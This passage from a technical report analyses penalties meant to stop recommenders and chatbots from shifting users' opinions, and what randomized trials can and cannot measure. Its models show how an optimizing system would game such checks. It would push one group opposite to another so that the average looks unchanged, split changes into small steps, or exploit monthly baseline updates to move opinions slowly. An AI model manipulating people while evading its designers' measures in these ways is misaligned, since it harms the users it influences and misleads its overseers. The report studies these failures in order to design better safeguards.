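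A chatbot could face the same incentive. Suppose a user believes a false rumour about a vaccine, and the chatbot earns a reward for correcting her. Without the chatbot, she would still believe the rumour, so her corrected belief keeps adding to the penalty. The chatbot could reduce the penalty by persuading her of the rumour again in a later conversation. This can happen with a per-user penalty as well as a population penalty, because her second change of mind cancels her first.

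Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem with a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. The robot gets one penalty for rescuing the vase and would get another for putting it back. None of the eight penalties led to offsetting with this baseline.

For opinions, a stepwise baseline has drawbacks. An article may persuade someone only after a week, so the designer has to predict each action's later effects. Splitting a change into small steps also lowers the penalty, as it did with a threshold and a baseline updated every month. With squared scoring, moving someone by one point adds 1 to the penalty in a single step, but only 0.1 in ten equal steps.

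### Cancelling a change in someone else

A penalty on the mean shift lets a system cancel a change in one person's opinion by shifting someone else's in the opposite direction. A small model invented for this report shows what the system would do.

The population consists of two groups of equal size. The system moves everyone in group 1 by a and everyone in group 2 by b. It gains g for each point it moves group 1 upward and nothing for moving group 2. Moving people takes effort, which costs c(a² + b²). The penalty is the square of the mean shift, multiplied by a weight λ:

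total reward = g·a − c(a² + b²) − λ((a + b)/2)²

Without the penalty, the system has no reason to influence group 2. With it, moving group 2 down brings the average back towards its original value. To find the best choice of a and b, we set the derivative of the total reward with respect to each of them to zero:

g − 2ca − λ(a + b)/2 = 0

−2cb − λ(a + b)/2 = 0

Solving the second equation for b gives:

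b = −λa/(λ + 4c)

So whenever there is a penalty, the system pushes group 2 in the opposite direction from group 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = g/(2c). Because a is positive and b is never positive, a − b equals the total movement, |a| + |b|. This total doesn't depend on the penalty weight λ, so it stays the same however heavily the designer penalizes the mean shift.

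The table uses g = 2 and c = 0.5. The last column shows what would happen if the system could not influence group 2.

| Penalty weight λ | Group 1 moves | Group 2 moves | Mean shift | Average individual change | Average individual change if group 2 is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | +1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | +1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
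| Very large | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty creates a second manipulation without reducing the total, although a designer who monitors only the average would think it works. The system can always move group 1 up a little and group 2 down by the same amount without affecting the average, so only the gain and the effort determine how far apart it pushes them. If group 1 started with the higher opinions, the gap between the groups widens by two points at every penalty weight.

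The penalty spreads the movement more evenly, which reduces the average squared change from 2 to 1. A designer who thinks large changes are much worse than small ones might consider this an improvement, but the people in group 2 probably wouldn't.

The total stays constant only because both groups are equally hard to move. When group 2 is easier to move, the penalty increases total manipulation. For example, if group 2 takes half as much effort to move as group 1, a very large penalty weight raises the total movement from 2 to 2.67. If group 2 takes twice as much effort, the total falls to 1.33.

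The result also depends on the system gaining more from one group than from the other. Suppose it gains g₁ per point from moving group 1 upward and g₂ from group 2. The best policy then satisfies:

a + b = (g₁ + g₂)/(2c + λ)

a − b = (g₁ − g₂)/(2c)

The penalty shrinks the push that both groups share but has no effect on the difference between them. When the gains are equal, there is no difference, and the penalty works as intended. It therefore works well against a nudge that moves everyone the same way, but poorly against a system that gains from changing different people in different ways, which is likely with personalized recommendations.

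A stepwise baseline helps only if the pushes happen at different times. If the system moves group 1 first and group 2 later, each push shifts the average at its own step and incurs a penalty. But a platform serves many people at once, and simultaneous pushes in opposite directions cancel out within a step.

Comparing the full distributions works better when the groups start far apart, as the two camps do. If both groups start with the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, pushing one up by a point and the other down by a point gives a Wasserstein distance of only 0.37. The average individual change is 1, and only a per-user term would measure all of it.

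No published experiment appears to have tested whether a recommender or chatbot would learn to offset in this way. Chatbots clearly have the ability to do so, though. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so its arguments were meant to move supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions.

### Stopping one person's gain from paying for another's loss

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues deal with a similar cancellation in people's welfare. They train an agent to consider others who will use the same environment after it has finished. The agent has a set of value functions and a probability for each one. Each function measures how well things can go for someone from a given state.

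If the agent receives the average of these values as an extra reward, it can make up for harming one person by helping another. To prevent this, they cap each value at its starting level before averaging:

extra reward = sum over value functions of probability × min(value at the end, value at the start)

Suppose two people start with a value of 10 each, and the agent's action raises one to 14 and lowers the other to 6. With equal probabilities, the plain average stays at 10, so the agent loses nothing. With the cap, the first person counts as 10 and the second as 6, so the gain no longer offsets the loss and the average falls to 8.

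In one example, several agents want to play with a doll in turn. An agent rewarded for the plain average leaves the doll closer to most of the others. With the cap, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would disadvantage one of the others.

For opinions, the effect of the cap depends on what the value functions measure. If a person's value is highest when their opinion stays at the baseline, no change can raise it, so the cap never applies and the formula is just another per-user penalty. The cap is more useful if the value functions measure whether people are better off. Giving someone accurate information then incurs no penalty, but it can't offset the penalty for misleading someone else.

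That would also ease the conflict between penalizing influence and allowing people to learn, but only if the designer knew who was better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain realistic value functions, and they note that different people's gains may be on very different scales. Their experiments use small simulated worlds with physical tasks. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing method to avoid some harmful effects on what others know and believe, though only in certain cases.

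Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that even with the cap, the best policy might involve causing harm and doing just enough good to counterbalance it. This is possible because the formula applies the cap to each value function, and a single value function may combine the interests of several people. If one value function adds up the values for the two people in the example above, it is 20 both before and after the action, because the gain and the loss cancel out before the cap applies.

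## What a trial can and cannot measure

If an AI changes people's opinions but leaves the population's distribution the same, as when two people swap views, only a per-user penalty counts those changes. But calculating that penalty requires knowing how much the AI changed each person's opinion, and even a perfectly run experiment can't reveal that.

In a randomized trial, the designer randomly assigns people to use the system or not, and later surveys both groups. If the groups are large, their opinions would have had nearly the same distribution had nobody used the system. The control group therefore shows the distribution of the population's opinions without the system, and the other group shows the distribution with it. From these two distributions, the designer can calculate the mean shift, the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance.

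The baseline also depends on the control group. Kalla's control group used an unmodified chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of covert argument compared with an ordinary chatbot rather than with no chatbot.

### One person, one condition

Each person in a trial is in only one group. Someone who used the chatbot and ended up at +2 might have been at +2 without it, or at −3. Statisticians call a person's positions in the two conditions their potential outcomes. Induced change is the difference between the two, so a trial cannot measure it for any one person, because it reveals only one of that person's potential outcomes.

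The average induced change is an exception, because it equals the difference between the two groups' averages. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, explain that a trial is enough whenever a quantity splits into one part for each condition. The squared change doesn't split this way:

(position with − position without)² = (position with)² + (position without)² − 2 × (position with) × (position without)

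The last term multiplies two numbers that nobody ever observes for the same person. The absolute change has the same problem.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of harm that a trial cannot detect. In one group of patients, a drug saves 80% and kills the other 20%. In another group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the other 40%. Suppose half of those unaffected patients would survive either way. A trial would then show survival rising from 20% to 80% in both groups, and no amount of data from it would reveal that the drug kills a fifth of the patients in one of them.

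### How many people changed their answer?

A trial can still limit the possibilities. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give the smallest and largest possible overlap between two groups of known size in one population. If 70% of people own a bicycle and 60% own a car, at most 60% own both. At least 30% own both, because the two shares add up to 130%.

Suppose a share p of people support a policy with the system and a share q support it without. Some people, a share s, would support it in both conditions. The share whose answer differs between the conditions is then p + q − 2s. Applying the bounds to s gives:

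|p − q| ≤ share whose answer differs ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

| Support without the system | Support with the system | Fewest people changed | Most people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| 3% | 4% | 1% | 7% |

If support for a policy is 50% in both the control group and the group that used the system, the system may have changed nobody's answer or everybody's. If support is 50% in the control group and 51% in the other, the system may have persuaded 1% of people to support the policy and changed no one else's answer. It may also have persuaded 50% to support the policy and 49% to oppose it, leaving only 1% with the same answer.

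A larger trial would make the estimates of p and q more precise, but the range from 1% to 99% would remain even if the designer knew both shares exactly. A simple comparison does need a large trial, with about 39,000 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 51%.

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, find that even a very large trial may not establish how a treatment affected a single person. If between 5% and 95% of people in each group have a given outcome, the only prediction guaranteed to be right for 95% of people is that the treatment helped them, harmed them or did nothing.

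The share of people affected is easier to estimate when the outcome is rare. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial of 50,000 people in which a treatment helps 3% and harms 1%. The outcome occurs in about 1.0% of the control group and 3.0% of the treated group, so the formula puts the share affected between 2.0% and 4.1%; the true share is 4%. A trial could therefore be quite informative about how many people a chatbot draws into or out of a fringe belief, but not about how many change sides on an evenly divided issue.

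Penalizing the largest possible share of individual changes would let the system reduce its penalty by shifting public opinion. If support without the system is 50%, the system could have changed the opinions of up to 100% of people when it leaves support at 50%, but only up to 90% when it raises support to 60%. Penalizing the smallest possible share avoids this, but that share is just the size of the mean shift, which a population penalty already covers.

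### Positions on a scale

When positions are numbers, pairing the two groups' positions in order, from lowest to highest, gives the lower limit on the average individual change, which is the Wasserstein distance. Pairing them in reverse order, lowest with highest, gives the upper limit.

Suppose two people's positions are 1 and 3 without the system, and 2 and 6 with it. Pairing the positions in order gives changes of 1 and 3, a total of 4. Pairing them in reverse gives changes of 5 and 1, a total of 6. In a larger population, putting any two people back in order never increases the total, so the total is smallest when everyone stays in order and largest when the order is fully reversed.

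Kawakami and Tian prove that the same two pairings give the limits for a broad class of measures, including the average squared change, and that these limits are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more information. Absolute change on a scale with fixed ends also belongs to this class.

The table shows what a very large trial would reveal about the four changes to the made-up population.

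| Change | Lower limit (Wasserstein distance) | True average individual change | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone moves up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B: ten people go from −5 to +5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| C: 250 people on each side swap sides | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| D: each side moves one point outward | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The lower limit is correct for A, B and D, but the designer can't tell that from the trial. The results for C would look exactly like those of a system that affected no one.

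### What background information adds

Covariates are facts about people that the designer records before the trial, such as their age, party or existing opinion. The designer can calculate the limits separately for each group of similar people and then average them. This requires no assumption beyond random assignment.

Suppose half the population supports a policy before the trial and half opposes it. At the end, the designer finds the following.

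| Opinion before the trial | Support without the system | Support with the system | Share whose answer the system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 95% | 80% | 15% to 25% |
| Opponents | 5% | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| Everyone, ignoring earlier opinion | 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |

Overall support is the same with and without the system, so the totals alone can't show whether it changed anyone's answer. Splitting people by their earlier opinion shows that it changed the answers of at least 15% and at most 25% of them. A chatbot that argued against everyone's existing view, as Kalla's did, could produce this pattern. Penalties computed within groups also rely on splitting people up in this way.

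The benefit of covariates depends on how well they predict people's final opinions. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the system doesn't change the distribution, either overall or among people with the same earlier opinion. Without covariates, the average individual change could be anything from 0 to 1.60. If earlier opinions have a correlation of 0.8 with final opinions in both conditions, the upper limit falls to 0.96. With a correlation of 0.95, the limit is still 0.50, which is larger than the change Kalla measured after an openly persuasive conversation.

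In *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) use covariates to analyze an experiment on news and voting. In 2005, researchers offered a random group of people in Virginia a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, then checked who voted in the 2006 election. Ji and colleagues estimate the persuasion rate, which Jun and Lee (2018) define in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* as the share of people who would act after exposure to a message, among those who wouldn't act without it.

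Using only the turnout of 2,400 people, Ji and colleagues could only place the persuasion rate between about 6% and 97%. Adding 43 background variables, including whether people had voted before, lowered the upper limit to about 37%. The lower limit didn't improve, and after allowing for sampling error it was zero. The background variables therefore helped rule out very widespread persuasion, but the experiment could not establish that the offer persuaded anyone.

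Covariates can't close the gap completely unless they predict people's opinions almost perfectly. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2017), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, divide the differences between people's individual effects into a part that covariates explain and a part they don't. A trial can estimate the explained part but can't identify the rest, which would include the effects on two otherwise similar people who swap views.

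### Assumptions that narrow the range

A designer can get a more precise answer by making assumptions about how people respond. Ji and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski's principle that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The table shows what different assumptions imply when support is 50% without the system and 51% with it.

| Assumption | Share whose answer the system changed |
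|---|---|
| None | 1% to 99% |
| People who would support the policy without the system are at least as likely as others to support it with the system | 1% to 50% |
| The system turns nobody against the policy | 1% |
| The system doesn't change the order of people's opinions | 1% |

Wu and colleagues consider the assumption in the second row mild in many settings. In medicine, for example, a patient's general health affects how they would do with or without treatment. The same is probably true of opinions in most cases, because a committed supporter will usually remain one. But the assumption could fail for a system that targets people's existing views and is good at reversing them.

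Research on persuasion often assumes that there is no backlash, meaning that a message moves people in only one direction. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) lists the reactions this assumption rules out, such as moving the other way out of distrust or annoyance. If the assumption holds, nobody's change cancels anyone else's, so the difference between the trial's two groups equals the share of people who changed.

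Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, use a version of this assumption to study televised election debates. They count voters as consistent if their eventual vote matched the intention they stated before the election. They assume that a debate can help voters make up their minds but never confuses someone who had already decided, and that people surveyed after the debate are at least as likely to be consistent as those surveyed before it. They estimate that debates made at most about 3% of otherwise inconsistent voters consistent, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 8%. Without the two assumptions, the figure could be anything from 0% to 100%.

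The assumption may be reasonable for debates, but it makes less sense for a recommender that shows different content to different people or a chatbot that adapts its arguments to each user. Ji and colleagues do not make it even for a newspaper subscription, because earlier research found that media exposure sometimes lowers turnout.

If opinions are numerical positions, a designer can assume rank preservation, meaning that the person with the hundredth-lowest opinion without the system would also have the hundredth-lowest opinion with it. The average individual change then equals the Wasserstein distance. Kawakami and Tian consider such an assumption plausible when two treatments differ only in strength or in how people receive them, as with a short and a long version of the same programme. They add that trial data generally can't test it.

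Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, calls rank preservation a very strong assumption. In that study of American workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession, it would mean that job loss could not make any two workers swap places in the earnings distribution. Goyal and colleagues found changes of rank in opinions in deliberative polls, which is evidence against assuming rank preservation for conversations with a chatbot.

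Both assumptions also defeat the purpose of a per-user penalty. A designer wants such a penalty partly because it detects people who swap positions in the distribution. If we assume that nobody swaps, an absolute per-user penalty becomes a population penalty.

### Asking the same people twice

Many experiments on AI persuasion survey people before and after they use a chatbot. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants answered three questions that measured their attitude to an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, then answered them again straight after the conversation. This gives the designer two positions for each person.

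But starting positions are an imperfect baseline. Measurement noise may be the main problem over ten minutes, but over months people's opinions also change for reasons other than the AI.

Subtracting the control group's average change from the chatbot group's doesn't fix this. Suppose that without a chatbot, half the population would drift up by one point over six months and half would drift down by one, and that using the chatbot reverses each person's drift. The average size of the change is one point in both groups, so subtracting gives zero, even though everyone who used the chatbot ends up two points away from where they would have been.

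Researchers can also ask people directly whether their views changed. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 44% of those who discussed an issue with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views. Such answers reflect how people understand their own experience, but they are a poor measure of influence because people may not notice being influenced, as the autocomplete experiments suggest.

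Repeated surveys are more useful with a control group. Callaway uses earnings from three periods, the last after some workers have lost their jobs. The method assumes that, without job losses, the relationship between workers' earnings ranks in consecutive periods would have stayed the same. For example, if most high earners remained high earners between the first two periods, most would also have done so between the second and third. A worker's earlier earnings then help narrow down what they would have earned had they kept their job.

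Losing a job reduced earnings by 34% on average. Without the extra assumption, the share of displaced workers earning more than they would have in their old jobs could have been anywhere from 0% to 81%. With the assumption, Callaway concludes that the share was at least 10%.

A designer could do the same with opinions by surveying people twice before they get access to a chatbot and once afterwards. The assumption would fail if something else, such as the start of an election campaign, changed how quickly people reconsidered their views. Even if the assumption held, the result would usually be a range.

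Zhang and Richardson mention crossover studies, in which each person spends time in both conditions, as another source of information. This design works for a treatment that wears off completely, but someone who has heard a convincing argument can't go back to never having heard it. The X experiment suggests that the same problem would arise with recommenders.

A learned user model, such as the one Carroll and colleagues trained on people's choices, predicts each person's missing position. This gives the designer a single number, but a trial can only partly check it. If the model's predictions are distributed differently from the control group's opinions, the model is wrong. If the distributions match, the model may still have assigned the right opinions to the wrong people. Comparing averages within groups of similar people is a stricter test, but it can't check the prediction for any one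 person.

Ji and colleagues show that trusting a model too much can be misleading. When they treated the predictions of two machine-learning models as correct, they got lower limits of 16% and 19% for the persuasion rate, although the data couldn't rule out that the subscription had affected nobody. Their own method uses the predictions only to tighten the limits. In a randomized experiment, the limits therefore stay valid even if the model is poor, though the range between them is wider.

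### What the designer has to collect

A population penalty needs only anonymous surveys. Each answer needs a label for whether the person had access to the system, but no name or account, and the designer can survey different people each time. A platform could withhold the system from a random group of users and publish only the two distributions. To calculate limits within groups, it would also need background information. It could still link people's earlier and later answers with a random code and delete the code afterwards.

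If people who dislike the system's influence stop answering the trial's surveys, the remaining answers will no longer represent the population. A trial also measures only one version of the system, so the designer has to repeat it as training changes the system's behaviour. This is expensive if each comparison needs tens of thousands of answers. And if users pass their new opinions on to non-users, this violates Ding and colleagues' assumption of no interference, and the control group no longer shows what people would have thought without the system.

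A per-user penalty requires much more intrusive data. The designer has to track identifiable people's opinions over time, record what the system showed or told them, and predict what each person would otherwise have believed. Clicks and conversations can replace survey answers, but the platform then infers people's political views from behaviour they may not have meant as a statement of opinion.

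The resulting records would also be useful to anyone who wants to manipulate the same people. A model that predicts how much an article will change a reader's opinion can help a designer avoid such changes, but it can also help someone choose the article that will change her opinion most. Storing the data under account numbers instead of names offers limited protection, because the platform still has to know which account to show the next article to.

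## Combining the two penalties

A designer who wants to discourage both small one-way nudges and swapped views can use a *combined penalty*, which accounts for both individuals and the population. The designer could add the two penalties, set a separate limit for each, or compare distributions within groups of similar people. The scores and derivations below are original to this report unless attributed to a named paper.

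### Adding the two penalties

A squared per-user penalty already contains a population penalty. For any set of induced changes:

mean squared change = (mean shift)² + variance of the changes

The average of users' squared changes equals the squared mean shift plus the variance of the changes. The mean shift is what users' changes have in common, and the variance measures how much the changes differ. A squared per-user penalty therefore penalizes a one-way push, but gives it no more weight than any other movement. Adding κ times the squared mean shift raises the weight on the common part from 1 to 1 + κ and leaves the weight on the differences at 1.

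The table applies this to the made-up population of 1,000 people, with κ at 100.

| Change | Squared mean shift | Variance of the changes | Squared per-user score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone moves up by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| B: ten people go from −5 to +5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| C: 250 people on each side swap sides | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D: each side moves one point outward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

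The nudge in A now gets about as large a penalty as the polarization in D, and the swap in C still gets by far the largest. If each change raises the average task reward by 0.5 and the penalty weight β is 0.5, A now lowers the total reward by 0.005. Under the squared per-user penalty alone, A raised it by 0.495.

But the added term is also a square, so it too is small for small changes. Under the squared per-user penalty alone, a system that gains 0.1 for each point it moves people upward does best by nudging everyone by 0.1. With the added term, its best nudge is about 0.001, a hundred times smaller but not zero.

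Adding ten times the size of the mean shift, without squaring it, gives the same four scores as in the table, but the two versions differ for other changes. For a uniform nudge of 0.01, the squared version gives a penalty of 0.0101 and the unsquared version gives 0.1001. With the unsquared version and β at 0.5, a uniform nudge of any size gives the system no net benefit unless it gains more than 5 per point. For a uniform change of a whole point, the squared version gives a penalty of 101 and the unsquared version gives 11. The unsquared version is therefore stricter on tiny nudges and more lenient when a large piece of news changes everyone's mind, which is probably what most designers would want.

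### Does a per-user term stop offsetting?

A penalty on the mean shift alone gave the system in the two-group model a reason to push group 2 down in order to hide its push on group 1. Adding a per-user term with weight μ changes the total reward to:

total reward = g·a − c(a² + b²) − μ(a² + b²) − λ((a + b)/2)²

As before, a and b are the movements of the two groups, g is the gain per point from moving group 1 upward, c sets the cost of effort and λ is the weight on the mean shift. Since μ and c multiply the same quantity, the per-user term acts like extra effort. Replacing c with c + μ in the earlier solution gives:

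total movement = a − b = g/(2(c + μ))

a + b = g/(2(c + μ) + λ)

Only μ reduces the total movement. The mean-shift weight λ appears only in the second equation, so it limits how much the two pushes align but not their size. The table again uses g = 2 and c = 0.5.

| Mean-shift weight λ | Per-user weight μ | Group 1 moves | Group 2 moves | Mean shift | Average individual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
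| 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | +1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | +0.59 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Combining the penalties reduces both kinds of change, but the system still manipulates group 2, which it would leave alone if λ were zero. This again happens because of squaring. The first small push on group 2 adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, so some counter-push is always worthwhile.

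An absolute per-user term can end the offsetting. With λ at 9 and a per-user penalty of 0.9 × (|a| + |b|), the system moves group 1 by 0.2 and leaves group 2 unchanged. The mean shift is 0.1, the same as with no per-user term, but the average individual change falls from 1 to 0.1. The system also loses most of the gain it was getting from group 1. An absolute term still gives A and B the same individual score, so a designer who thinks that reversing ten people's views is worse than nudging a thousand would have to add something else.

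### The closest published design

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a combined penalty prevents both one-way nudges and swapped views. Lanzetti and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, measure individual and distributional change in the same simulations but penalize neither. The 2022 penalty from Carroll and colleagues has no term for the population's distribution.

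The simulated recommender from Mariano and Frasca comes closest to combining the two penalties. It sums each person's squared distance from the opinion they would settle on without recommendations, and adds a polarization term, the sum of everyone's squared positions. Individual deviation has a weight of 1 and polarization a weight of 0.4. In the model, a person's opinion on a topic depends on their neighbours, their inner beliefs, their opinions on related topics and the recommendations they receive. The test population has 20 people in four communities, with opinions on three topics.

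With those two weights, and counting only the change in polarization, the average scores for the made-up population are 0.014 for A, 1 for B, 50 for C and 5.4 for D. The design would therefore discourage swaps and outward polarization well, but the polarization term hardly raises the penalty for a one-way nudge. That term depends only on the distribution of opinions, but it is still a sum of one score per person, so it can't include the cross terms between people that distinguish a shared push from scattered ones.

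The two terms are also lowest at different opinions. For someone who would settle at 0.7 without recommendations, the deviation penalty is zero at 0.7, but the sum of the two terms is lowest at 0.5. With these weights, the penalties alone would favour moving every opinion 29% of the way towards zero. A designer who wants to penalize only the polarization that the system causes needs a baseline in both terms.

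Mariano and Frasca vary the polarization weight to show how it changes the balance with engagement and the other objectives. They don't vary the deviation weight or test swaps and coordinated nudges. The penalty scores each topic separately, so it has no term for people's views becoming aligned across topics. The recommender also has full information about everyone's opinions and how the network works, which Mariano and Frasca list as a limitation.

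The work does contain a useful result about how large the penalties have to be. The model measures engagement by multiplying a person's opinion by the recommendation, so it grows as both become more extreme. The penalties grow at the same rate, and whether they can contain the engagement reward depends on the weights. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, derive a condition that guarantees they can. When each weight is the same for every person and topic, it is:

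deviation + polarization + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² / (4 × (effort + mismatch))

Each word stands for the weight on that term. "Mismatch" penalizes recommendations far from the person's current opinion, and "effort" penalizes strong recommendations. With the simulation's weights, the left side is 2.2 and the right side is about 0.53. The engagement weight could rise from 0.6 to about 2.9 before the condition failed. Beyond that point, the usual guarantees no longer apply, and the paper gives examples in which opinions grow without limit or no best recommendation exists.

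This condition depends on the deviation and polarization penalties only through their sum, so either one could prevent runaway opinions if its weight were high enough, even though they treat changes A to D very differently. A stable system can still cause any of these four changes.

### Setting a separate limit for each

A designer can limit individual and collective change separately instead of deciding how to weigh one against the other. For example, each person's opinion might be allowed to move at most 0.5 points from its baseline, and the population's average at most 0.05. Training then searches for the behaviour that earns the highest task reward within both limits.

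These limits rule out all four changes. A breaks the limit on the average, C and D break the limit on individuals, and B breaks both. A limit on individuals alone would have allowed A.

Smaller versions of the same changes still pass. Everyone can move up by 0.05. If opinions were normally distributed around the midpoint with a standard deviation of 4 points, this shift would move about 0.5% of people across the midpoint and change the margin of a vote by about one percentage point. Each camp can move outward by 0.5, which widens the gap between them from 10 points to 11 without changing the average.

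Limits can cause offsetting too. In the two-group model, a system that faces only the individual limit moves group 1 up by 0.5 and leaves group 2 unchanged. If a limit on the average is added, the system also pushes group 2 down by 0.4, because this keeps the full push on group 1 with the least loss to its objective. The added limit therefore leaves group 2 worse off and raises the average size of individual changes from 0.25 to 0.45.

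The larger problem arises if the designer updates the baseline every month. The system can then move each camp outward by 0.5 every month without breaking either limit, so the camps reach the two ends of the scale after ten months. It can also complete the swap in C in twenty months by moving 250 people on each side half a point at a time. Replacing the limit on the average with a limit of 0.05 on the Wasserstein distance wouldn't prevent either change, but each would take 100 months.

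Keeping the original baseline would catch either plan in the second month, but over time people's original opinions become a less accurate guide to what they would think without the system. A control group that goes without the system for the whole period solves this problem for the population limit, but the designer still has to rely on predictions for the individual limit.

A strict individual limit is also a poor fit for a system that people consult to learn things. Someone at +5 on a false rumour could move no further than +4.5, however good the evidence against it. A penalty allows a larger change, because the reward for a correct answer can outweigh it.

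### Comparing distributions within groups

The designer can detect swaps by first grouping people by their earlier opinions, as in the trial example with supporters and opponents. A penalty based on these groups takes four steps to calculate.

1. Survey people before they use the system, and group those with similar opinions.
2. Randomly give some people in each group access to the system.
3. Survey everyone again, and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two conditions within each group.
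4. Average the distances, weighting each group by its size.

For change C, one group contains the 500 people who started at −5. All of them would still be there without the system, but with it half are at +5, so the distance is 5. The distance for the other group is also 5, so the average is 5. Changes A, B and D score 0.1, 0.1 and 1. All four scores match those from an absolute per-user penalty, but the designer doesn't need to know which individuals moved.

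The match is exact because everyone in a group has the same baseline position, so members have no different positions to swap. Real groups would contain a range of opinions. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from −10 to +10, nobody's opinion would change without the system, and the system gives each person the opinion of someone chosen at random. The overall distribution stays the same, but individuals move by 6.67 points on average.

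| Number of equally wide groups | Average distance within groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.33 |
| One person per group | 6.67 |

Even with only two groups, the score captures three quarters of the movement. Splitting groups further can never lower the score, because any way of matching people within the smaller groups is also allowed within the larger ones. When each group contains one person, that person's two positions can only be matched with each other, so the score equals the average individual change. Increasing the number of groups by splitting them therefore moves the score from a population penalty toward a per-user penalty.

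Mathematicians have a formal version of this measure. Zhang and Mukherjee (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Boltzmann Mean-Field Limits for Anchored Binary Opinion Dynamics*, study a model in which people meet in random pairs and adjust their opinions, but each person also has a private anchor that never changes. To compare two versions of the population, they define the anchor-preserving Wasserstein distance:

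distance = minimum, over matchings that pair only people with equal anchors, of the average |x − x̃|

Here x and x̃ are the opinions of the two people in a pair. This is a conditional Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes such distances as ordinary transport with an infinite cost for moving anything from one condition to another. *Dynamic Conditional Optimal Transport through Simulation-Free Flows* (2024) gives an equivalent description, the average of the usual distances within each condition.

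Zhang and Mukherjee use the distance to prove that opinions in their model settle into a stable pattern, and they don't propose it as a penalty. A designer could make it one by using each person's opinion before the system arrived as the anchor. The anchors have to stay fixed, because if the designer updates them every month, the system can again shift people's opinions a little at a time.

### What a trial can estimate within groups

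The identity for squared changes shows why groups help with measurement. A randomized trial can estimate the mean shift but can only bound the variance of individual changes. Ji and colleagues give the smallest variance compatible with the data when people are grouped by background information. This lower bound is the variance of the groups' average effects plus the average variance of changes within groups, calculated as if everyone kept their rank within their group.

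In C, one group moves up by 5 on average and the other moves down by 5, which contributes a variance of 25. Within each group, half the people move by 10 and half stay put, which contributes another 25 and brings the total to 50, the true value. More generally, adding the squared mean shift to this smallest variance gives the squared version of the within-group distance. Penalizing that distance therefore penalizes the least individual change that could explain the results.

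This works only while the groups are large. Two random samples from the same group never have exactly the same distribution, so the measured distance is above zero even if the system has no effect. Suppose a trial has 100,000 people in each condition, and final opinions within every group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the system has no effect, the measured distance averages about 0.006 with a single group, 0.06 with 100 groups and 0.18 with 1,000. Averaging over groups doesn't cancel this error, because it is positive in every group.

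With 100 groups, the false distance is larger than the 0.034 standard deviations that Kalla measured for covert argument. The designer could run a second control group, measure how far it appears to differ from the first, and subtract that difference. But a nudge much smaller than the noise would barely change the measured distance, just as it barely changes the sum of noisy individual scores.

Comparing only the averages within each group is less demanding. It also gives 0.1, 0.1, 5 and 1 for changes A to D, and upward and downward errors cancel within a group. But it does not detect changes that spread a group out around the same average.

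Ji and colleagues describe the same tension in choosing groups for a trial, where broad groups lose information and narrow ones contain too few observations. Their method uses a model's predictions to tighten the limits without sorting people into groups. A designer could use the lower limit as a penalty, though a poor model would make it too small.

An average over groups can also hide severe effects on a small group. If 2% of users are easy to manipulate and a system moves them by 5 points, the average rises by only 0.1, as much as in change A. For an agent that affects other people's welfare, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider two alternatives: giving each person a separate weight, or rewarding the agent according to whoever ends up worst off. Similarly, a designer here could give vulnerable groups a higher weight or penalize the largest distance in any group. The largest distance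 would be 5 in this example if the designer had put those users in their own group. With many small groups, though, the largest distance will often be in whichever group has the most noise.

### What still gets through

Grouping people by their earlier opinions doesn't detect swaps between people who started out alike. Suppose that, without the system, half of the people at −5 would drift up by a point and the other half would drift down by a point. A system that reverses each person's drift leaves the group's distribution unchanged.

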